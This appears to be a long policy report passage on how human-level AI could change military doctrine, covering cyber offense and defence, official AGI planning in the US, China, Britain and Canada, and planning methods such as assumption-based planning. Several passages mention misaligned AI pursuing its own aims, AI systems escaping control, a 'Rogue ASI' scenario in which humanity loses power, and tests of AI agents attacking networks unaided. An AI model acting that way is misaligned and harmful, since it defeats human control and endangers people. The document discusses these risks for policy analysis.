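Headquarters and front-line units know different things, so each would still need information from the other, however intelligent both became. Suppose a headquarters sees an enemy truck with a delay of five minutes. At 60 kilometres an hour, the truck may be five kilometres away by the time headquarters sees it, and a more intelligent headquarters would still have an old picture. The unit that can see the truck may not know that headquarters wants to follow it to a hidden depot.

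Communications are unlikely to be perfect in war. If they were, headquarters could see whatever its units saw, and this argument would be weaker. RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), a study for the British government, notes that command increasingly relies on computing and telecommunications networks that civilians own and defence ministries don't control. An enemy can jam or damage these networks, and units that lose contact will have to act on the aims they already have.

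AI may even help people practise mission command. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* describes a Ukrainian soldier whose software flags a probable artillery position, so that he can request a strike without reading every report behind the warning, while headquarters continues to study the wider battle. The example illustrates the idea without testing it, but it fits the RAND reasoning.

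This is the firmest of the four findings, and it confirms existing doctrine, though more narrowly than officers might like. The argument is about where information is, so it would apply equally if every local commander were a machine. Manuals also base mission command on trust between people who have trained together. That part would need rewriting if the subordinate were software, even if headquarters and the front line still divided the work in the same way.

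### Cyber attack against defence

Cyberattackers have an advantage today because they need only one flaw in millions of lines of code, while defenders have to protect all of it. Burdette and colleagues think AI could reduce that advantage, chiefly by writing software with fewer flaws.

In an invented example, a network's software has 200 flaws, and an attacker has an independent 1 per cent chance of finding each one, which gives about an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one. If AI raises the 1 per cent to 3, the attacker is almost certain to find at least one. If AI also removes 95 per cent of the flaws before anyone installs the software, only ten remain, and the attacker's chance falls to about 26 per cent. But armed forces keep old software for decades, and until they replace it, the improved attacker can still look for all 200 flaws.

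Sulmeyer's *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026), also from RAND, gives more reason to worry about that interval. He argues that cyberattacks have rarely had large strategic effects because attackers struggled to predict the results, worked under complicated secrecy rules and had too few experts for sophisticated attacks at scale. AI agents would mainly relieve the shortage of experts. Burdette and colleagues are writing about the long term, so both papers could be right, but a manual for the next few years should give Sulmeyer more weight. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) distinguishes between the side that has the advantage and the side that AI helps more, since AI could help defenders more and still leave attackers ahead.

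The UK government's AI Security Institute tests how far AI models can get in attacking simulated networks. Such a test can show that a model is able to carry out a long attack without human help, which matters a great deal for Sulmeyer's argument. It can't show whether attack or defence has the advantage, because it measures only the attacker. The designers of a simulated network also normally make sure that some route to the goal exists, whereas a real network may have none, or may have staff who notice the intruder and disconnect the machine.

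Simulations of cyberattacks can overstate the military threat, because a successful break-in must also be timed to help the operation. To blind an air-defence system, an attacker has to disable it when the aircraft arrive and keep it disabled for long enough. Simulations can also understate the threat, since a real attacker may try thousands of networks, bribe an employee or spend far more on computing than the testers did.

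Defensive AI creates a weakness of its own, because an enemy who takes control of a system that watches a whole network can see and alter everything the system can. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* finds that vulnerabilities of this kind already existed but have greater consequences once a force depends on AI to see and decide. Burdette and colleagues expect that attackers will always get into some networks. Doctrine therefore still has to tell units how to fight when their networks fail or give them false information, even if the long-term trend favours defence.

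### Weisiger's case for a smaller revolution

The RAND team divides warfare into contests and analyzes each one. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, asks more directly what a country would gain from having AGI first. Weisiger, a political scientist, does not claim to know whether AGI is close. He thinks it would bring real military advantages, but that people overstate them because they forget how hard it is to win a war against a competent enemy.

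His first reason is that good opponents avoid being predictable. Suppose an attacker can strike in the north or the south, and the defender can guard only one of them strongly. The attack succeeds 20 per cent of the time against the strongly guarded side and 80 per cent against the other. If the defender chooses a side by tossing a coin, the attacker has a 50 per cent chance of success on either side. Even a perfectly intelligent attacker couldn't improve on that without knowing the result of the toss.

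Weisiger uses the German conquest of France in 1940 as a historical case. Germany deceived the Allies about where the main attack would come, but the Allies could have cut off and surrounded the attackers if they had understood sooner and moved troops to the Ardennes. An AGI might have found the best plan available, but that plan would still have been risky.

Unpredictability protects a defender much less if the opponent understands the contest better. Real war offers far more than two choices, and the defender has to know which options to mix and how often to use each. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) reports a program with superhuman play at Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. Human players can be unpredictable in that game, and the program still plays better than they do. Chess has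 fixed rules and a program can practise it endlessly, so the result doesn't carry over directly to war.

Weisiger also expects an AGI to have blind spots, especially at first, because current AI solves difficult problems but makes elementary mistakes. Enemies would look for and exploit those mistakes. Existing precautions would also limit an AGI, since he says AI has no reliable way into an "air-gapped" computer, one physically disconnected from other networks. The Stuxnet worm did reach isolated equipment in Iran's nuclear programme, probably on a USB stick, but that was a slow operation against one target, and the same method could not disarm a country overnight.

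On land, troops who disperse, stay under cover and give up ground when they have to are very hard to break through. An AGI might find the route through such a defence with the fewest losses, but Weisiger thinks it would still involve heavy losses. He expects AI to make well-supplied defences even stronger. Like Biddle on the Gulf War, he expects the new technology to widen the gap between prepared and unprepared armies but to give less of an advantage against an advanced army.

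### A better general or a faster weapons industry

Most of this argument treats AGI as a better general, who makes smarter and faster decisions with roughly the forces that exist today. But some people expect AI to compress decades of weapons development into a few years, which would change the forces themselves. In the coin-toss example, better weapons might raise the attacker's chances from 20 and 80 per cent to 60 and 95. The attack would then succeed 77.5 per cent of the time, even if the defender were as unpredictable as before.

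The difference is clearest in production. Weisiger argues that modern firepower destroys equipment so quickly that even a force directed by AGI would need constant replacements. A force that has 10,000 drones, loses 1,000 a day and builds 200 a day would run out in 12 and a half days, however well it fought. But this limit holds only if AI improves fighting and not production. If AI raised output tenfold, the factories would deliver 2,000 drones a day and the stock would grow.

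A government can't count on that improvement arriving in time. Factories need materials, power and machine tools, and an enemy can bomb them. The race is already partly about production. *Mutually automated destruction* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that American officials concluded after a Chinese parade in September 2025 that their programme for uncrewed combat aircraft was behind China's. Anduril began making a similar-looking drone in Ohio the following March, three months ahead of schedule. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) suggests that large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems could help the United States defeat a power with larger forces. If that power also builds them in large numbers, the side with more factories may regain the advantage.

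Weisiger also argues that enemies adapt to new weapons. In Ukraine, the armies responded to drones with jamming and then with nets over roads. CNAS (2024), an American think tank, found that drones gave neither side a decisive edge, partly because each could quickly buy or copy what the other used. Many of the parts were commercial. A weapon that an AI designed in secret would be harder to copy, and an enemy who needed a year to counter it would be in trouble if the next weapon arrived in two months. Adaptation makes a decisive lead doubtful when both sides innovate at similar speeds, but much less so if one side innovates ten times faster. Large-scale production is difficult to hide, though, and may give the slower side some warning.

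Weisiger accepts that "wonder weapons" would change war dramatically, but he argues that two older limits would remain. One is nuclear retaliation, and the other is that winning battles doesn't by itself achieve what a government went to war for. Lack of military strength was not why the United States failed to establish the governments it wanted in Afghanistan and Iraq. It also did not achieve its aims against Iran in the 2026 war, and Iran still controlled the Strait of Hormuz when Scharre wrote.

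AI might help an occupier with propaganda, but Weisiger doubts that any message can make people act against their core interests. He adds that people may resist more strongly if they suspect a message comes from an enemy's AGI. Cheap robot soldiers could let an occupier stay longer, since fewer of its own people would die, but the United States stayed in Afghanistan for 20 years without establishing a lasting government there.

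How much this limit matters depends on the country's aim. A faster weapons industry might bring a quick victory, which could be all a country needs to sink a fleet or seize an uninhabited island. But if it wants 20 million people to accept a new government, it would still need their cooperation after its drones had won, and better command and weapons production do not secure that cooperation.

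## What official doctrine and planning say about human-level AI

Weisiger, Hopkins and Zweibelson write in their own names, and military units don't have to follow their advice. The people who issue official guidance have said much less about human-level AI, and most leave it out. A few have called it a grave but uncertain danger, helped write scenarios about it, or ordered a committee to study it.

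### Leaving it out

American joint doctrine omits human-level AI almost automatically, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff base doctrine on capabilities that already exist. Writers on doctrine can also omit it deliberately. In 2021, Vestner noted that "currently only narrow and task-specific AI exist" and that efforts to build AGI were under way, then discussed doctrine for narrow AI. Scale AI, which sells AI to armed forces, proposed new American doctrine in *Agentic Warfare*. The proposal does not mention AGI, although the company's founder, Alexandr Wang, co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*.

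The case for leaving human-level AI out of doctrine is that people have to be able to use doctrine now. An air-defence crew opens the manual to learn where to put its launcher tonight, and a chapter about a machine nobody has built wouldn't help. Writing that chapter would also require guessing what the machine could do, which is harder than the task the Pentomic division's designers failed at. And if something unforeseen appears, American commanders are already free to depart from the manual.

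When doctrine leaves out human-level AI, readers don't learn which advice might fail if such AI were developed. Suppose a manual tells units to carry three days' fuel and to confirm any surprising order by voice. Human-level AI would hardly change how much fuel a truck burns, but it might make a familiar voice worthless as proof of who is speaking. Yet the manual would give both instructions the same authority.

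In his paper, Vestner expects that doctrine "will probably continue to be created and revised by humans", while AI does narrower jobs such as checking whether a force follows its doctrine. This is reasonable for narrow AI, but the forecast holds only because he set AGI aside several pages earlier. A human-level system could, by definition, do most of the drafting and revising. Some of his other advice doesn't depend on excluding AGI. For example, he wants doctrine to settle whether a force regards AI as a tool or as an agent, which becomes more urgent as AI improves.

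### Rules for autonomous weapons

Officials can also write a rule that doesn't mention AGI but might still work once it exists, if the wording doesn't depend on what the machine can do. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive is policy, not doctrine, but doctrine has to agree with it. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites a congressional researcher's explanation that the rule does not require manual control. A person can assess the situation and decide to deploy a weapon, which may then operate by itself. That would make as much sense for a very intelligent weapon as for a simple one.

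The directive's weak point is the word "appropriate". An officer who believed that an AI made better decisions than his staff could conclude that very little human judgment was appropriate. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the directive's review process for an "urgent military need". Congress now requires notice of each waiver within 30 days, but by then the weapon could be in use. News that a rival had built AGI would surely count as urgent, so the review might be waived when people would most want it.

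The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and updated it in 2023. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another update within 90 days and a review every year after that, "to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems". A yearly review is a big improvement on an 11-year gap, provided the reviewers are willing to change the text.

Other official statements have different implications depending on the kind of AI, though their wording doesn't make this clear. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, wrote in a January 2026 strategy memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment means that an AI reliably does what its makers or users intend.) With narrow AI, imperfect alignment might mean a bad list of targets that an officer can reject. With human-level AI, it might mean that software doing the work of a whole headquarters pursues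 its own aims. Trump asked for more caution in his June memorandum. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) lists reliable, steerable and controllable AI systems as one of the memorandum's four pillars. A staff officer following both documents would have to decide for himself how much misalignment is acceptable in a system he is supposed to be able to control.

Scale AI would replace general phrases about human judgment with graded authority, under which software might advise, recommend or "orchestrate", depending on the task, the level of headquarters and the stakes. Machines could take over much of supply planning fairly soon, but decisions that could kill people or escalate a war would need more human judgment and legal review. Units facing jamming would get simpler tools than a well-connected headquarters, with clear instructions for what to do when the tools failed.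 Scale AI also wants every exercise to produce new doctrine notes and procedures, in what it calls a "living loop".

Scale AI is a vendor that would profit if armed forces reorganised around AI agents, and it offers no evidence for its claim that whoever does so fastest will have the advantage. The idea of graded authority is still good, because an officer can apply it more easily than the word "appropriate". The living loop would shorten the time between editions, but troops would have to relearn their procedures after each one. Exercises also test only today's AI, so the loop would keep doctrine up to date with AI that forces already have but give little warning of a sudden jump in capability.

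### "Super Intelligence" in American manuals

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", wherever they used to write "artificial intelligence". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that he had complained to the United Nations a week earlier that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". The change makes it harder to tell whether an American government document deals with superintelligence.

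The new term, "Super Intelligence", for now has the same meaning that American law gives to "artificial intelligence", according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, including a program that predicts when a ship's pump will fail. Trump's science adviser had until late November to propose a new legal definition, but only Congress can adopt one.

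The Navy applied the order to doctrine within weeks. *U.S. Navy Mandates Shift in All Official Communications* reports that all new or updated doctrine, tactics and procedures for autonomous systems or decision aids must reflect "Super Intelligence" governance. The policy also covers wargame documents and strategic assessments, and *A 'super' rebrand* (Simkins, 2026) lists operation orders as well. On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. The office's programmes continue unchanged, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*.

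A future Navy manual could thus use the term "Super Intelligence" throughout without ever discussing a machine more intelligent than its crew. Official documents that do discuss such a machine will need another term for it. The change could also confuse foreign readers. A Chinese analyst might reasonably assume that a new American manual on Super Intelligence in combat covers more than targeting software.

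### Intelligentized warfare and the Party

China's best-known recent text on strategy is the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's National Defense University. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, calls it a turn in Chinese doctrine because it makes "intelligentized warfare" the main model of future conflict. Since the 1990s, Chinese strategists had written about "informatized" war, in which networks and information gave the advantage. In intelligentized war, the advantage comes from machine intelligence and from people working with machines.

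Mayer writes that the textbook "opens the door to speculation about AGI", but he quotes no passage from it that mentions AGI, and the speculation is his own. For his claim that Chinese writers treat AGI as an extension of intelligentization, he cites a separate Chinese article from 2024. Mayer's article is short, and he is a doctoral student in business administration, so it is weak evidence of what the PLA thinks. The clearest Chinese discussion of AGI and war is still the newspaper essay by Rong and Hu, who work at the university that published the textbook.

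Mayer is more useful on the Communist Party's control of the armed forces. He says the textbook makes intelligentization inseparable from the Party's guidance, and Chinese doctrine consistently requires the "absolute leadership of the Party". He infers that military AI will have to be politically reliable, which officials might ensure by filtering its training data or its answers. In wartime it might have to protect the regime as well as fight efficiently. According to the textbook, units need some flexibility, but AI is mainly a way for senior commanders to decide faster, not a reason to delegate.

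A machine commander therefore could not give advice that embarrassed the Party, even if the advice was correct, and it would serve the men at the top instead of replacing them. If Burdette and colleagues are right that local units will always know things that headquarters doesn't, using AI to centralise command would also deny the PLA some of AI's benefits.

Mayer also argues that China has fewer legal and ethical restrictions than democracies and might therefore field an immature AGI sooner. This is compatible with his account of Party control because the two claims concern different decisions. A government might let a machine choose which ship to sink but not whether to continue the war. Rong and Hu's insistence on human control suggests that caution about machines that kill is not confined to democracies.

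### RAND Europe's study for the British government

In March 2024 the British defence and foreign ministries commissioned a one-month study of how military AI might matter at the level of national strategy. The researchers reviewed about 200 sources and interviewed more than 50 people from governments, NATO, industry and universities. RAND Europe's *Strategic competition in the age of AI* presents the resulting framework for thinking about the subject, and not a set of scenarios.

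RAND Europe complained that discussions of military AI often concentrate on a few famous topics, such as killer robots and AGI, and neglect the rest. Its own list of the most critical risks and opportunities still includes the potentially catastrophic dangers of "any future emergence of Artificial General Intelligence". These views are compatible, because a danger can be severe and still get too large a share of the attention.

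RAND Europe warns that AGI could be a disaster but attaches no date or probability. It lists AGI alongside faked videos and terrorists with bioweapons, which ministries can start preparing for today. AGI might change how each of those other dangers works, so treating it as one more item on the list probably understates how much the others depend on it.

### The Ottawa scenarios

On 26 March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, held a more detailed exercise in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. About 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and company representatives, spent the day considering what AI might mean for national security by 2030. Cass-Beggs and da Mota published the findings the following year in *AI National Security Scenarios*, as their own opinions.

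They built the scenarios from three uncertainties. AI progress could follow any of five paths, from a stall to exponential growth. People might or might not be able to control the systems reliably. The most advanced AI might belong to many developers, a few or only one. From the 30 possible combinations, they chose five that seemed challenging and neglected.

| Scenario for 2030 | State of AI | Military or political danger |
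|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Barely better than in 2026, but more reliable | Cheap autonomous weapons force armies to re-equip fast |
| Precarious Precipice | Beats people at many tasks but falls short of AGI | A sudden way to find mobile nuclear weapons upsets deterrence |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more owners control superintelligences | Rivals miscalculate and start a catastrophic war |
| Hyperpower | One owner controls the only superintelligence | The owner imposes a global tyranny |
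| Rogue ASI | Nobody controls the superintelligence | Humanity loses power or dies out |

Even AI Stall, the mildest scenario, would challenge military doctrine. Capabilities hardly improve for years, but armies still have to re-equip quickly because autonomous weapons have become cheap and common. The balance between the great powers stays much the same, while their lead over countries without AI grows. A staff that doubts AGI will ever arrive can therefore still learn from the exercise. In Precarious Precipice, a country can fall behind by adopting AI too slowly or become fragile by adopting it too fast, and it can't safely settle on a moderate pace alone if its rivals keep accelerating.

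None of the five Ottawa scenarios has AI that stays at the human level. Cass-Beggs and da Mota left that out because "AGI is likely a highly transitory and unstable state". They expect that the owner of the first human-level system could run many fast copies of it and soon reach superintelligence. They may be right, but an intelligence explosion is not certain. If progress slowed near the human level, armed forces would have plenty of competent artificial staff officers and no superintelligence. That is one of the easiest futures for a doctrine writer to prepare for.

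They included two scenarios in which people control a superintelligence, although they consider such control highly unlikely if superintelligence arrives soon. They did so because some companies and governments are aiming for that control. This is a sensible way to choose scenarios, because a plan that rivals believe will work can start a war even if it would have failed.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota conclude that governments must prepare for AGI or superintelligence within five years. They write that even at a 5 per cent chance, an illustrative figure rather than their forecast, "it would be irresponsible for governments to ignore such possible developments". A chance that small would justify writing a contingency plan, which has few drawbacks. Their larger proposals, such as a worldwide ban on building AGI until a legitimate body judges the risk tolerable, have much bigger drawbacks and would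 need a more careful argument.

For armed forces, they suggest arms-control agreements, limits on AI in important military decisions, and agreed rules for sabotage and retaliation based on ideas from Hendrycks and colleagues. This advice is for cabinets and diplomats, and someone would still have to turn it into instructions for a brigade or a ship.

### The AI Futures Steering Committee

The United States has gone further by addressing AGI in law. Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the yearly defense policy law, ordered the defense secretary to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The section, reproduced in full in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), requires the committee to write a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist, including those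 "that approach or achieve artificial general intelligence".

The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it together. Members include the second-ranking officer of each service, several under secretaries and the head of the Pentagon's AI office. The under secretary for policy, who normally has to approve autonomous weapons, is not on the list, though the secretary may add others.

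Besides writing that policy, the committee must forecast which technologies could lead to AGI and how adversaries might use AI, including their "doctrinal trajectories". It must analyse how advanced AI in American networks would affect doctrine, training and future commanders. It must also find ways to counter an enemy's AGI and produce a strategy for adopting advanced AI, including how people could override it and how commanders would keep oversight of mission command.

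This comes closer than anything else in American law or policy described here to addressing what AGI would do to doctrine. Congress asked about doctrine for the AI that America adopts and about the doctrine of its adversaries, but it didn't ask the committee to mark the advice in existing American manuals that an enemy's AGI would invalidate. The committee could do so as part of its work on countering AGI, and the vice chairman would be well placed to suggest it.

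Congress also did not define AGI, although its arrival date depends on the definition. A committee that wanted to avoid trouble could choose a demanding definition and report that AGI was far away.

The deputy secretary must send Congress a report by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the committee might meet only three or four times before then, because Congress requires just one meeting a quarter. The committee has no staff or budget of its own, and its busy members may hand the work to subordinates with less power. As of 30 June 2026, no public document showed whether the committee existed, though the Pentagon does not have to announce it. Senator Jim Banks had asked in March for a briefing on the plans.

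Another Pentagon office has a large task and few people. It was assigned to oversee responsible use of AI in 2022, and by February 2026 it had filled three of its ten posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

The committee's legal authority ends on 31 December 2027, after 21 months. That leaves 11 months after the report to spread its findings, which Basumallik and colleagues think could matter more than the report. If the Metaculus forecasters are right that the first general AI system will arrive in October 2032, the committee will have been gone for almost five years by then, so someone else will have to monitor any developments it recommends tracking.

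The same act created a team to assess the AI models that the Pentagon already uses. The team has until June 2027 to write its standards and until January 2028 to apply them to major systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and systems still in research don't count. Basumallik and colleagues worry that this could exclude some of the most powerful models. For example, the team would have no duty to assess a secret prototype with 40 users, even if it were close to AGI.

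### The Super Intelligence Force and talks with China

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force of officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) lists only non-military duties for it, which are to coordinate the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies.

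The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation, according to later press accounts of its charter. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists finance, energy, transport, farming and emergency services among the sectors it will examine. Armed forces depend on several of these, and an attack on them could strand troops at home, as in Hopkins's story. But protecting a power grid is a separate task from writing doctrine for units that have to fight without power.

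The force does include Pentagon officials. Hegseth is a member, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, is a vice chair. By law, the under secretary also sits on the AI Futures Steering Committee, and the head of the Pentagon's AI office reports to him. If the two bodies share any work on AGI, Michael is the most obvious person to connect them.

The US–China dialogue on AI that followed Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in September 2026 has no authority over either country's doctrine. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reported that hours before Xi arrived, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, rejected calls for a slowdown, saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". American planners should therefore not expect the talks to give them more time. The talks could still help in smaller ways, such as by giving each government a quick way to tell the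 other that one of its AI systems had escaped control. A headquarters under an unexplained cyberattack would then have a better chance of finding out whether it was at war.

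## Methods for writing doctrine whose assumptions may fail

Doctrine writers can't wait until they know when human-level AI will arrive, because units need doctrine to train with in the meantime. Armies have always had to write doctrine without knowing what the next war would be like, and some of the methods they and their advisers have developed could also help with AI.

### Howard's advice

The British historian Michael Howard gave the best-known advice in a 1973 lecture. He was tempted to declare that whatever doctrine the armed forces were working on was wrong, and that this did not matter. What mattered was their "capacity to get it right quickly when the moment arrives" (quoted in Barno and Bensahel 2020, *Falling into the Adaptation Gap*). Howard still thought military thought in peacetime could keep doctrine from being too badly wrong.

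In *The Background to Military Adaptation*, Murray (2014) repeats Howard's point and attributes most of the error to things that armed forces can't control. In *Military Adaptation in War*, Murray (2009) is more critical of how they respond to the error, arguing that most commanders try to impose their prewar ideas on the war they are fighting and adapt only after great losses.

David Barno, a retired American general, and Nora Bensahel, a defence scholar, found that how quickly the military corrected its errors depended on who had to correct them. When roadside bombs began killing Americans in Iraq, soldiers and marines started making armour in their maintenance shops, and the idea spread quickly. But the Army and the Marine Corps resisted buying better-protected vehicles for several years, until the defence secretary, Robert Gates, intervened. General George Casey, who commanded in Iraq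 from 2004 to 2007, never revisited his basic assumptions about the campaign, although security kept getting worse.

Correction in peacetime can take longer still. *Lessons from the Past*, an essay from the Association of the United States Army, describes how the Army needed 13 years and three manuals after Vietnam to get its doctrine "right enough", even though it was preparing for an enemy it had studied for decades.

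### Israel's learning machine

Meir Finkel, an Israeli brigadier general, tried to turn Howard's advice into a system in *On Flexibility* (2011). He argues that armies rely too much on intelligence and on predicting the future battlefield, which generally doesn't work. He thinks they should prepare to recover from surprise, and that four layers of flexibility make this possible. Senior officers have to welcome ideas that challenge official doctrine. Units need several ways to do important jobs, so that one enemy invention can't disable them. Commanders need practice in thinking for themselves and permission to act on their ideas. The army also needs a fast way to spread lessons during a war.

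Finkel's *PRISM* article *AI Singularity and the Growing Risk of Surprise* applies this to the battlefield singularity that Kania described. Kania had urged American forces to pay attention to people and organisation because they might lose their technological edge. Finkel offers the Israeli army's "learning machine" of 2014 to 2019 as an example of how to do so.

The Dado Center, which Finkel commanded, helped generals rethink their plans. It had them begin with their own army, rather than with the enemy as officers usually do, and assume that the army's current concept was inadequate. They looked for gaps between their doctrine and reality, then for opportunities such as a new technology or an enemy weakness. They then drafted a strategy and looked for threats to it before anyone approved it. Finkel admits that this is awkward for a commander, who has to convince his troops that the current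 plan is sound, because war could start at any time, while privately accepting that it may no longer be relevant.

Israeli exercises made failure and surprise normal. A battalion's mission could change just as an exercise began, and planners gave the imaginary enemy new weapons and tactics that division staffs had to identify and counter. From 2014, the chief of staff and his closest advisers took part in a yearly "thinking exercise" without troops. Its surprise scenarios were a "mental vaccination" against another shock like the Yom Kippur War of 1973. The army also used a computer test to measure how well officer cadets noticed changes in an enemy's behaviour, and gave extra training to those who struggled.

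In wartime, "learning officers" at brigade and division headquarters prepared daily sessions on what had gone wrong. A central office collected the lessons and sent solutions back to the units within 24 hours. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Adapt, Innovate, and Adapt Some More* calls this kind of sharing "horizontal dissemination", because a neighbouring unit can learn from an attack before suffering one itself.

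Finkel assumes that Western armies will have to invent the last 30 per cent of their doctrine in the field. This guess is useful to a doctrine writer because it implies that the other 70 per cent has to be solid enough to build on.

Finkel's evidence has limits. He is describing a system he helped to run, gives no figures on whether it improved results in combat, and concedes that training in the wartime system was uneven. He also says that Israeli thinking about future war did not deal with AI singularity. Years of practising for the unexpected did not prevent another disastrous surprise on 7 October 2023, when Hamas overran the Israeli army's border defences. That doesn't refute Finkel, who writes mainly about recovering from surprise.

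### When the first battle is decisive

Howard's advice works only for a force that survives long enough to follow it. In October 1973 Egyptian infantry with guided missiles destroyed many Israeli tanks that attacked without enough infantry or artillery. The Israelis changed their tactics within days and crossed the Suez Canal before the war ended, less than three weeks after it began. By early June 1940 the French had also learned to defend in depth, which worked better against German tanks than a thin line, but they had already lost many of their best divisions.

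The margin depends on the rate of loss as well as the speed of learning. If an army needs ten days to correct its doctrine and loses 3 per cent of its remaining strength each day, it will have 74 per cent left by the time it has done so. If it loses 30 per cent a day, it will have less than 3 per cent left. With a 24-hour system like Israel's, it would still have 70 per cent left at that higher rate. Faster learning can therefore make up for a much more destructive enemy, though not for one that destroys nearly everything in the first hour.

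AI could also make each correction go out of date sooner. Finkel's system worked against human enemies such as Hezbollah and Hamas. If an enemy AI changed its tactics every six hours and a lesson took 24 hours to circulate, the tactics would change four times while the lesson circulated.

Barno and Bensahel think the danger is greater for the United States than for its rivals. An aggressor can choose the time and method of attack, and might disrupt or defeat a stronger force before it adapts. The United States mostly defends existing arrangements, so it will probably have to adapt under fire.

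AI might speed up the defender's learning too. Clark, Patt and Crone, in a report for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argue that the country that first builds the capacity to learn as fast as operations unfold will dictate terms to others. They also want American forces to make small, calibrated moves in peacetime and study how rivals respond. This would allow some correction of doctrine before a war, at least for weapons the rival is willing to reveal. A government with a decisive new AI capability would have good reason to hide it until it mattered.

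An army can therefore correct many mistakes in the field, but it needs some way to find in advance those that would destroy it before it could correct them.

### Assumption-based planning

James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed a method for this, called assumption-based planning, for the US Army. They published it in 1993, when the Soviet Union had collapsed and the Army no longer knew whom it would have to fight. Most planners begin with a forecast and write a plan to suit it. Dewar began with an existing plan and asked what had to be true for it to work. His method has five steps:

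1. List the plan's assumptions, including those that nobody wrote down.
2. Find the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force planners to rewrite the plan, and vulnerable if it could plausibly fail while the plan is in use.
3. Choose signposts, which are observable events that would show an assumption is failing.
4. Take shaping actions to keep the assumption true.
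5. Take hedging actions to limit the damage if it fails anyway.

AirLand Battle, the Army's doctrine at the end of the Cold War, had an assumption that fits the definition well. According to AUSA, it relied on a friendly host government to keep order behind the front, protect supply routes and look after civilians. This was reasonable when the task was to defend West Germany or free Kuwait. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 to remove its government, there was no such government to rely on. A signpost would have been easy to choose, since the staff should have known that the assumption no longer held as soon as they were ordered to plan for overthrowing a government.

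The safety of the American home base is a harder case. The October 2022 edition of *FM 3-0*, the Army's main operations manual, warns that a strong enemy could observe, disrupt or attack forces at any stage of a deployment, even at their home stations. The Army has given up part of the assumption that Hopkins criticised. But a division still can't go overseas unless enough ports, railways, power stations and headquarters keep working and its soldiers believe the order to leave is genuine.

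That assumption is load-bearing, and it is also vulnerable if AI could disable several of these systems at once within the manual's lifetime. The table breaks the assumption into parts and lists how a staff might handle each one. The signposts and thresholds are illustrative.

| What must stay true | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ports and railways can move a division | A cyberattack stops a major port for over two days | Pay operators to replace old control software | Practise loading ships from paper lists |
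| Bases have electricity | AI agents seize a realistic copy of a grid's controls without human help | Agree with utilities which connections to cut | Keep generators and 30 days' fuel |
| Soldiers can trust a deployment order | Testers get a unit to move with a faked order | Restrict who can issue such orders | Confirm orders through a separate channel |
| Troops can leave without losing control at home | AI-directed violence breaks out in several cities | Plan with governors and police | Decide in advance which units stay behind |

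A staff has to set its thresholds beforehand. Otherwise each port closure will look like a special case, especially to officers whose preferred plan depends on the port. Someone also has to watch for the signposts and have the authority to reopen the manual for revision.

Listing the assumptions is the method's weakest step. People overlook assumptions they have never had reason to doubt, and a group of Army officers will tend to overlook the same ones. Hackers, railway managers and foreign officers could help find them, and an AI system might be good at finding unstated premises in a long manual. But none of them can list an assumption about a capability that nobody has imagined.

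### Robust decision making and regret

Assumption-based planning improves a doctrine but gives no rule for choosing between two doctrines. The usual rule is to estimate the chance of each future and pick the doctrine with the best average result. For human-level AI, informed people disagree too much about those chances for the average to be very informative.

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for plans whose assumptions may fail. Analysts run a proposed plan through thousands of simulated futures and look for the conditions under which it fails. They then change the plan to cope with those conditions and run it again. The aim is a plan that does reasonably well across many futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

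Some analysts compare plans by their regret, an idea from the statistician Leonard Savage. A plan's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best available plan for that future. The "minimax regret" rule picks the plan whose largest regret across all the futures considered is smallest.

The table below gives invented scores from 0 to 10 for three doctrines in three futures. Each future covers only the years when the doctrine is in use. The number in brackets is the regret.

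| Doctrine | No human-level AI | Gradual arrival | Abrupt arrival | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For today's war | 10 (0) | 4 (4) | 0 (2) | 4 |
| For human-level AI | 3 (7) | 8 (0) | 2 (0) | 7 |
| For today's war, with signposts and hedges | 8 (2) | 7 (1) | 1 (1) | 2 |

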